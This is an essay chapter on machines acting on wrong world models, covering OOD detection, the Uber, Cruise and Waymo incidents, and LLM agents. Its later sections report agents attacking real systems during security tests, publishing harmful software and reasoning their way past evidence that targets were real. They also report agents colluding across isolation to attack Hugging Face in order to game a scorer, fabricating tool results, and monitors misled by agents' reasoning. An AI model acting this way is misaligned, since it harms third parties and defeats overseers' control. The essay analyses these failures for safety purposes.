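Engineers who verify a program formally have to write a model of its surroundings. Machine learning lets them skip much of that work. They show a program many labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. This became the dominant method of image recognition after 2012, when a neural network from the University of Toronto won an annual contest by a wide margin. Norbert Wiener had at first exempted learning machines from his warning about literal-mindedness, but he later withdrew the exemption. Driverless cars, which rely on learned models to perceive the road, have since provided a practical test of whether the warning applies to learning machines.

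### Distribution shift

Learning removes some mismatches. Nobody could list every shape a pedestrian can take, just as McCarthy could not list everything that might be wrong with a rowboat, but a program can learn most of the shapes from examples. This assumes that the program will keep receiving inputs like those examples. A distribution shift is a change between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Pilots caused one for Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor when they began to weave.

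In a hypothetical case, a program recognises pedestrians correctly 99 per cent of the time by day and 80 per cent of the time at night. If 95 per cent of the test pictures show daylight, it scores 98 per cent. A taxi company then uses it mainly after dark, so that 90 per cent of the pictures it processes show night scenes, and its accuracy falls to 82 per cent. The test result was accurate for the test pictures, but nothing in the program detects that the mixture of day and night scenes has changed.

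In that case the right answers stayed the same and only the inputs looked different, which researchers call covariate shift. In semantic shift, the program is given an input for which it has no right answer, such as a picture of an aeroplane when it was built to sort cats from dogs. Engineers want a program to keep working when the light changes, but to give no answer when shown an aeroplane.

### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

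A standard classifier has no way to decline. Suppose it sorts pictures into cars, trucks and buses. It calculates a score z for each label, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^z for that label ÷ the sum of e^z over all labels.

Scores of 5, 1 and 0 have exponentials of 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 98, 2 and 1 per cent (they add up to 101 because of rounding). The exact probabilities always total 100 per cent, whatever the picture shows. If it shows a dog that shares the features the program uses to tell cars from trucks, the program may label it a car with 98 per cent confidence. This figure has the same weakness as the 99.9 per cent certainty at Thule.

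The formula also discards the overall size of the scores. Scores of −2, −6 and −7 might suggest a poor match with every label, but they produce the same 98 per cent. Some methods of out-of-distribution detection, the detection of inputs unlike the training data, therefore use the largest score instead of the probability. A simpler method, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016, flags an input when its highest probability is low. It would miss the dog, because the highest probability there is 98 per cent.

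### Likelihood and the limits of detection

Another approach is to train a generative model to learn what the training pictures look like. The model assigns a likelihood to every possible picture, and unfamiliar pictures should get low ones. But in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the kind of picture they were trained on. The researchers suspected that the models captured low-level statistics instead of content.

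A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each picture has 1,000 pixels, and the brightness of each pixel varies independently around an average with a standard deviation of 1. A picture's log-likelihood is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared deviations. That sum is about 1,000 for a typical training picture, so its log-likelihood is about 500 below the constant. For a duller picture whose pixels vary half as much, the sum is about 250 and the log-likelihood is only about 125 below. The duller picture therefore gets a vastly higher likelihood, and a uniform grey rectangle would get the highest, although the training data contained no pictures so dull.

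One fix is to test whether the sum is close to 1,000, since for training pictures it rarely differs from that by more than 150. This test catches the dull picture and the grey rectangle, but misses a picture with the usual amount of variation in an unfamiliar pattern.

Zhen Fang and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a program can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs at all. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that in some settings it cannot. The basic difficulty arises even with a single measurement. Suppose familiar readings scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of them. If unfamiliar readings scatter in the same way around 2, a rule that flags everything above 1.64 catches 64 per cent of them. If they scatter around −2, the same rule catches almost none. The familiar data are identical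 in both cases, so the designer cannot use them to choose between flagging high readings and flagging low ones. Flagging both extremes at the same false-alarm rate catches about 52 per cent in either case.

Fang and colleagues find that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, go further in defending detection, which they say works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish a strict guarantee, under which one amount of training data is enough for every case, from a looser one, under which the amount depends on the case. Several problems that are impossible under the strict guarantee become solvable under the looser one. A safety engineer would find the looser guarantee harder to use, because nobody can tell when the program has had enough training data without knowing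 which case applies.

### How well detection works

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the problem is more fundamental than a flaw in any particular method. A classifier's confidence measures how strongly it favors one label over the others. The distance between a new picture and the training pictures, measured in the classifier's learned features, shows only whether those features are unusual. Neither gives the probability that the new picture comes from a different source than the training pictures. A classifier with no label for dogs learns what separates its labels from one another, but its training does not require it to learn what separates all of them from a dog.

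They demonstrated this by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showing it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats. A common distance method ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Methods based on confidence can also make the opposite error. When a familiar photograph contains several objects, the classifier can be unsure of the label, and the method then treats the photograph as unfamiliar.

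Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They set each alarm for unfamiliar pictures so that it went off for only 5 per cent of familiar ones. On average, the alarms based on confidence or scores missed more than 60 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures.

The false-alarm rate matters as much as the miss rate, as it does with residual tests. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector with those error rates examines 100,000 inputs. It catches 40 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and flags about 5,000 familiar ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. An operator would soon learn to ignore it, as Washington Metro staff did their track-circuit alarms.

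The same researchers tried the usual remedies.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to be unsure about a sample of foreign pictures | Detected most new kinds of object better, but lost over 10 per cent in accuracy on altered versions of familiar pictures |
| Add an "unseen" label | Worked only for objects similar to the examples given for that label |
| Measure uncertainty about the classifier's own parameters | Became less useful as the familiar data increased |
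| Use larger models and more data | Helped, but familiar and foreign pictures still overlapped in the largest model |
| Use a generative model | Better models of the familiar pictures sometimes detected foreign ones less well |

Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to label anything else "unseen", using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It correctly labelled bottles and cans "unseen", but not hamsters or mice, which are more like porcupines. The researchers name driving as a setting where this remedy is unrealistic, because every unfamiliar thing on the road is different.

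Their figures come from single still pictures, including some chosen to be hard. A car sees an object many times through several sensors, so the figures should not be read as its error rates. Li and colleagues also accept that training on a wide range of objects generally improves detection. The best practical reply is that a car can avoid an object without naming it. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect that something solid is in the way, and the car can brake for it. This works if the rest of the software handles unidentified objects sensibly, which the software in Uber's test cars did not.

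### An agent can have a world model without checking it

Some researchers hope that a capable system will acquire an accurate model of the world just by learning to act in it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of this. They consider an agent that can pursue a wide range of goals, each made up of as many as n steps in order. Its chance of success is always at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance. From such an agent's choices alone, an outsider can estimate the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

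√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The outsider offers the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both be met, such as having a door open in more than six out of ten attempts, or in six or fewer. A competent agent picks the more likely result, so the outsider can use a series of such choices to estimate how often the door opens. Because the outsider can learn this from the agent's behaviour, the agent must contain the information in some form. This is a much stronger result than Conant and Ashby's, whose "model" could be a rule that always prescribes the same action.

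The formula also allows an agent to miss rare events. If n is 51 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for an event that happens half the time. For an event that happens once in 100 times, the error can be as large as 0.02, so the agent's model may give it a probability of zero or of three in 100. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent need not learn rare transitions, though these are often the important ones in safety work.

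The theorem assumes that the probabilities never change and that the agent can observe the full state of its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. But an agent can contain a model without checking it. Like Conant and Ashby's theorem, the 2025 proof does not show how a delivery robot trained before a bridge closed would discover the closure. Richens and colleagues say that their result does not establish how an agent uses its model or what the agent knows.

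Two points favour learning here. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed earlier that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model, which is more than the 2025 theorem requires. And if engineers can extract an agent's model, they can check it against the world themselves. The 2025 team recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals, but the agents' world had only 20 states and five actions.

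### Tempe, 18 March 2018

An Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the car hit her. The system reported no faults, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict that she would enter the car's path until it was too late to stop.

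| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
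| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed the object's classification, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Suppose a pedestrian is 6 metres from the car's path and walking toward it at 1.4 metres a second. A second later she is 4.6 metres away, and a program can use the two positions to predict that she will reach the car's path in about 3.3 seconds. A program that has just discarded the first position cannot calculate that she is getting closer.

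Without an object's history, the software relied on the typical goal for that kind of object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

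The sensors had therefore supplied the data the software needed, but a programmed rule discarded it. The repeated reclassification was also a sign of trouble, because objects on a road do not turn from vehicles into bicycles and back, but no rule made the car slow down in response.

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, either the car was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not warn the operator that the delay had begun. If the system then calculated that the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it slowed the car only gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h). Braking at the permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared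 as soon as the system recognised the emergency would have cut that to about 18 miles an hour, ignoring the time brakes take to build up force.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for its poor safety culture and for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn, and had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. This left one person to do the kind of long, uneventful monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain.

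Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross between junctions. Uber also removed the one-second delay. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The simulation is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure, but it could not test for failures that had not yet been discovered.

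### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Five years later, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her first and thrown her into the taxi's lane. Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that reconstructs what followed.

The taxi hit the woman at 18.6 miles an hour (30 km/h) and stopped within two seconds, with her underneath. Its collision software was using an inaccurate track of her position and classified the impact as a side collision. The software was designed to respond to a side collision by pulling over to the outermost lane, to get a damaged car out of traffic, but after a frontal collision with a person it should have stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane,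 so it looked for a better place to stop. About a twentieth of a second after halting, it moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

This fits the definition closely. Pulling over would have been reasonable after the collision the software had recorded, and Exponent found no failure of hardware or software. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

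The car stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others as her body resisted the movement, and the software treated this discrepancy as a fault. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). A crude check on the wheels limited the harm, although the system had not identified the reason for the discrepancy. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving, which had not required their permission.

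Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided the woman by starting to brake 0.78 seconds beforehand, when she landed in its lane, but it sent the command only 0.25 seconds beforehand. Exponent adds that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the car should have slowed much earlier. It had accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Nearly two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the car's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software compared each path only with the car's route and not with the other path.

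Koopman's argument is persuasive about design, because a car that detects trouble developing in the next lane has reason to slow down even if it cannot predict what will happen. It is less clear that slowing earlier would have prevented the injury in this case. Both sides agree about the car's second movement. Exponent writes that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

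The tracking problem differed from Uber's. The software had calculated her location incorrectly, an error that no label would have corrected. The car braked for the occupied space in front of it without needing a label, and after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Exponent therefore concluded that the changing labels did not contribute to the pullover.

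Cruise published Exponent's analysis with a report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report omitted General Motors' internal discussions. The report is still severely critical of Cruise's management. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day, but the company relied on a video to show it instead of mentioning it aloud. Poor internet connections probably kept officials in three of the meetings from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise changed the software and issued a recall in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

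### School buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, became the largest American operator of driverless taxis. In September 2025 one of its cars in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the bus's flashing lights or stop sign from its angle. If so, the car's model included a stationary bus but not the signals that made passing it illegal.

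The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 similar violations that autumn, and in December Waymo recalled the software in roughly 3,000 cars. The district said that some violations had happened after Waymo updated the software, and the NTSB began an investigation in January 2026. A human driver who misunderstands the school bus rule affects one car, but Waymo's whole fleet shares the same software, so the repeated violations were in this sense a common-mode failure. A correction also reaches every car, once engineers find one that works.

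On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, and some blocked junctions. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm what they saw, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that the answers came late.

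The cars had detected something unusual and requested help, so they were not being literal-minded at that point. The difficulty was in answering the requests. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. If a blackout raises the number to 20 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute, and after 15 minutes 150 cars are waiting. The newest of them will wait another 15 minutes. Waymo had planned for its cars to need help one at a time, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once. The company said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less help.

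### Crash rates

Accident reports cannot show how safe driverless cars are compared with human drivers. That comparison requires crash rates measured over a large number of miles. According to Cruise, the October 2023 accident was its first injury to a pedestrian in over five million miles. The 95 per cent confidence limits for that rate run from about one injury per million miles to one per 200 million, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison with human drivers.

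Waymo has far more data. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) without a human driver, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with those of human drivers in the same areas. They counted crashes by severity, regardless of fault, and adjusted the human figures for where Waymo drove and for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

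Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re and colleagues, including some from Waymo, instead used liability claims, which depend on who was responsible. Waymo's cars led to two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Property damage claims were 88 per cent lower than expected.

The reductions are too large to be explained by small errors in the figures for human drivers, and two different methods gave similar results. However, Waymo employees worked on both studies, and the company chooses where and in what conditions its cars drive. The sample is also too small to show whether the cars reduce deaths. American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to have fewer than one in 56.7 million miles.

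A driverless taxi can have a low crash rate and still make literal-minded mistakes. It doesn't drink or look at a phone, so it can avoid many ordinary crashes, but it can also keep driving with a person underneath it, which an alert driver would not do. Crash statistics also leave out cases where the car's model of the world is wrong but nobody is hurt. If a car passes a stopped school bus while no child is crossing, that mile still counts as safe.

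## Agents built on language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model is a program trained on a very large collection of writing to continue a given text. From 2023, developers increasingly connected these models to tools for searching the web, running programs or editing files. Engineers call the combination an agent. An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of its work so far, writes some reasoning and calls a tool. The agent then adds the tool's output to the record and repeats the loop.

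The agent's world model comes from its instructions, what its tools return, and its training, which supplies general knowledge up to a certain date. Much of this model is in ordinary words, some of which the agent wrote. For example, when the record of its work grows too long, the agent summarizes it and works from the summary, a step called compaction.

Earlier machines such as the heater and MYCIN could represent only what their designers had provided for. A language model can write "the sensor may have fallen out of the window" even if nobody planned for that possibility. But it may fail to raise such doubts when it should, or raise them and act no differently. Its written reasoning is imperfect evidence of either failure, because a model can respond to something it never mentions.

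### False and outdated tool outputs

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 tasks, such as booking travel or managing files, and introduced a fault into one tool call in most trials. In some trials the tool returned an explicit error, and in others a plausible wrong value, such as a number changed by 20 to 60 per cent. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an explicit error and 58.8 per cent of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials with no fault. If they would have reported problems at that rate anyway, the wrong value prompted a reaction in only about 44 per cent of the trials where they would otherwise have reported nothing, compared with 88 per cent for the explicit error.

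The agents could have checked, because a repeat call would have returned the right value. Telling them in the prompt to check each result did not make them notice more faults. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their simpler counterparts, although they changed their plans more often. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, and many of the missed faults had no clear effect on how the task ended.

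In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that noticing errors is only part of the problem. In one experiment, they replaced the right answer in web search results for 418 factual questions with one that had once been correct or was easy to confuse with it. The results might name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor of Germany, as the current one. On average, the models repeated the false answer in 68.0 per cent of cases.

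That figure alone does not show a fault, since people give a model a search tool to supply information it lacks. But the false result also replaced the right answer in 56.4 per cent of cases where the model had answered correctly without searching. All 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without searching, yet several named Albert II when given the doctored results. In a smaller test of four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, the corresponding figures were 33 to 40 per cent.

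Yang and colleagues also altered the numbers that a calculation tool returned. They could read the full reasoning of two models, and that reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 per cent of the runs that ended in the false answer. In 64 to 73 per cent of those runs, it also included the correct value. Across searches and calculations, agents that passed on false content warned the user only 4.2 per cent of the time.

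The agents could often reject a false result when it came from the user instead of a tool. Six models adopted 40.2 per cent of the false results from the calculation tool, but only 1.8 per cent when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had a tool to call. Telling the agents to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent for calculations, and from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent for searches. This is compatible with Kraishan's result, because an instruction may change how an agent responds to a conflict without helping it notice more conflicts.

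### Failed tools and impossible tasks

A tool can also return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents then made up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the prompt. The outcome depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply included a clear failure message. Agents that received one reported the failure honestly.

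Some agents recognise that they cannot do a task as instructed. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an agent arranging disaster relief had to check that supplies were available before requesting them, but the researchers had removed the tool for checking. Claude Opus 4.7 pointed out the missing tool and offered the user three options. GPT-5.5 said the tool was unavailable, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to proceed. Another agent called no tools and made up the results. A single case cannot show how often agents respond correctly. A missing tool is also easier to spot than a false value because the agent has a list of its tools.

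### Test or reality

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers test agents in simulated environments before release, so an agent may have to judge whether the people and computers it deals with are real. It can mistake a simulation for reality or reality for a simulation, and even a correct judgement can cause trouble for the testers.

| | Agent takes it for a test | Agent takes it for reality |
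|---|---|---|
| It is a test | The agent may behave differently from how it would in use | The agent behaves much as it would in use |
| It is reality | The agent may harm people it regards as fictional | Ordinary use |

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5. Newer models from each company did better than older ones.

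A model can rank transcripts well by how likely they are to be tests and still set the cutoff in the wrong place. When six models judged real coding sessions, about half of their answers classified the session as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this answer. Some errors of this kind are understandable. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the real conversations that detectors mistook for tests often involved users trying out a model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

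The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separately measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked about a transcript and whether it raises the possibility unprompted during a task. Unprompted suspicion can be rare. In *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks. Among the episodes with step-by-step control and readable reasoning, the reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in only 6 per cent. The models rarely remarked that the scene was simulated, although the camera images did not look like photographs. One model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse to pour a liquid, but then poured it.

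The difference between test prompts and real ones may also show in a model's internal activity without appearing in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models distinguished the two.

### What Anthropic's models had been told

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this had happened. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

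According to the prompt, the models were in a simulation without internet access. It set no limits on where they could look for the text. The machines were in fact connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. The models at first treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise.

All three models came across signs that their targets were real.

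| Model | Runs | What it recognised | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The company's systems were real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | On the real internet, its plan would be a real attack | Decided it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | The system it had entered had no connection with the exercise | Concluded that the system was real and stopped |

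Mythos 5 came close to the right answer early in the run, when it wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet it was using was fake, because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for its secure connections and because the computers gave the year as 2026. Both the organisations and the date were real. Anthropic does not explain why the date seemed suspicious, but a model whose training data ended earlier could easily find the present unfamiliar. If that was the reason, the model noticed a distribution shift but mistook it for evidence that the internet was fake.

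Mythos 5 never reconsidered its belief that it was in a simulated exercise. It published harmful software in a public library, and 15 real systems ran it. When automated scanners began to install the software, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. A belief that any realistic detail is part of the simulation is very hard to correct, because any new evidence against it can be explained the same way. The filter in Doyle's example likewise treated a constant residual as noise.

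Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, and says the models' false belief was "arguably" reasonable. This is convincing for the early part of each run. The prompt was false, and security exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was weak evidence of a real one.

It is less convincing once a model has seriously considered that the target may be real. Suppose that finishing the exercise earns 1 point and attacking a real company loses 1,000. Continuing is then worth it only if the chance that the company is real is below 1 in 1,001, so even a model that is 95 per cent sure it is in a simulation should stop. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal whatever the model believed.

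The Opus 4.7 runs fit the definition of literal-mindedness least well, because the model recognised that the systems were real. In two of the four runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, so it was still mistaken, but about what it had permission to do. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic gives this assumption as the reason whenever a model knew the systems were real and continued, but its account of the individual runs mentions the assumption only for those two. In the other two, the model may simply have given too little weight to the harm.

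The internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped after it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that it stopped, but acknowledges that six runs of different exercises cannot show that newer models are safer.

### When the doubts do not change the action

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security test in which Mythos 5 tried to plant harmful code in a public software project. The project was maintained by real people, whom the model called "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a false belief explained the attempt.

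Researchers took the summary that the agent was working from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating all the tools, or asked it directly about the situation. When asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered after about four additions that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions.

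Five other models also often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is not evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, so this pattern supports their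 description of the behaviour as motivated reasoning.

These follow-up experiments were simulations, so a model that wrote that the maintainer was simulated would have been right. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. The simulated setting makes the experiments weaker evidence of how models would behave in real use, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 gave one answer when questioned and acted on another.

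A direct prohibition worked much better than evidence. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulated tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" reduced attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

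In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission in 82 per cent of runs. An automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this reply as consent, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automated. Asking was sensible, but the exercise had no human operator to answer, whereas Waymo's cars at the dark traffic lights could reach people, though they were slow to respond.

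Both results resemble Kraishan's, in which agents usually reacted to an error message but often missed a wrong value. The agents changed their behavior more reliably when they were told something explicitly than when they had to infer it from the facts.

Mythos 5 is a borderline case of literal-mindedness, because it could tell what kind of world it was in when asked, but this ability made little difference during the task. Mars Polar Lander likewise never checked its touchdown signal against its altitude. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to test this.

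### The attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic had begun its review because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

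OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. Unlike the agent that made up its results in the disaster-relief case, many of them recognised this, but instead of reporting it, they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, and joined because they thought it would help the other agents cheat.

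If so, the agents understood the most important facts about their situation, and the fault lay in their goals. The warning about literal-minded machines, at least in its modern sense of machines with a wrong world model, does not cover this failure. The failure is closer to Norbert Wiener's example of a machine that learns to win a war game by the rules, however much harm its own side suffers.

The agents did have one important false belief, that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not found the answers in the intended way. Within hours they had found a way to generate the answers the test required, but because of this belief they went looking for information about the scorer, which led them to Hugging Face. With a correct model of the scorer, they might have simply submitted the answers and left Hugging Face alone, although that would still have been cheating.

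The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read transcripts from the company. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they disclosed in it any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised continuous monitoring of test transcripts, stricter checks on suppliers and more training against the kind of persistence Mythos 5 had shown. It thought a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in training. AISI strengthened the isolation of its test environments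 and began to monitor tests with language models.

Better isolation reduces an agent's authority, and monitoring makes its actions easier to observe. But a monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning may be misled by the same false premise, which would be a common-mode failure. Järviniemi and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's run, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify what it did.

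A monitor works better when it has its own evidence. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a second model checked the agent's work against what the tools had returned, which reduced invented answers and helped agents recover correctly. For Anthropic's tests, an engineer could have done a comparable check without a language model by trying to reach the internet from the machines before the tests began.

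## Why the warning has been repeated for over seventy years

Dekker and Woods think one reason the accidents continue is that each is treated as a separate design fault. Uber corrected its tracking software, Boeing corrected MCAS, and after the security incidents of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute corrected the faults they had found. Dekker and Woods also say that companies define "the automation" so narrowly that they can say it did not fail, that people who know the outcome see a way out that the crew missed, and that immediate gains outweigh distant risks. Some sceptics suspect that the warnings are repeated simply because they help researchers win grants.

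### One fault at a time

Specific faults often have specific remedies. If MCAS had compared the two angle-of-attack sensors, it would very probably not have caused either 737 MAX crash. Dekker and Woods do not deny this, but they object that the next accident will come from some other false assumption, and comparing those sensors will not help with that.

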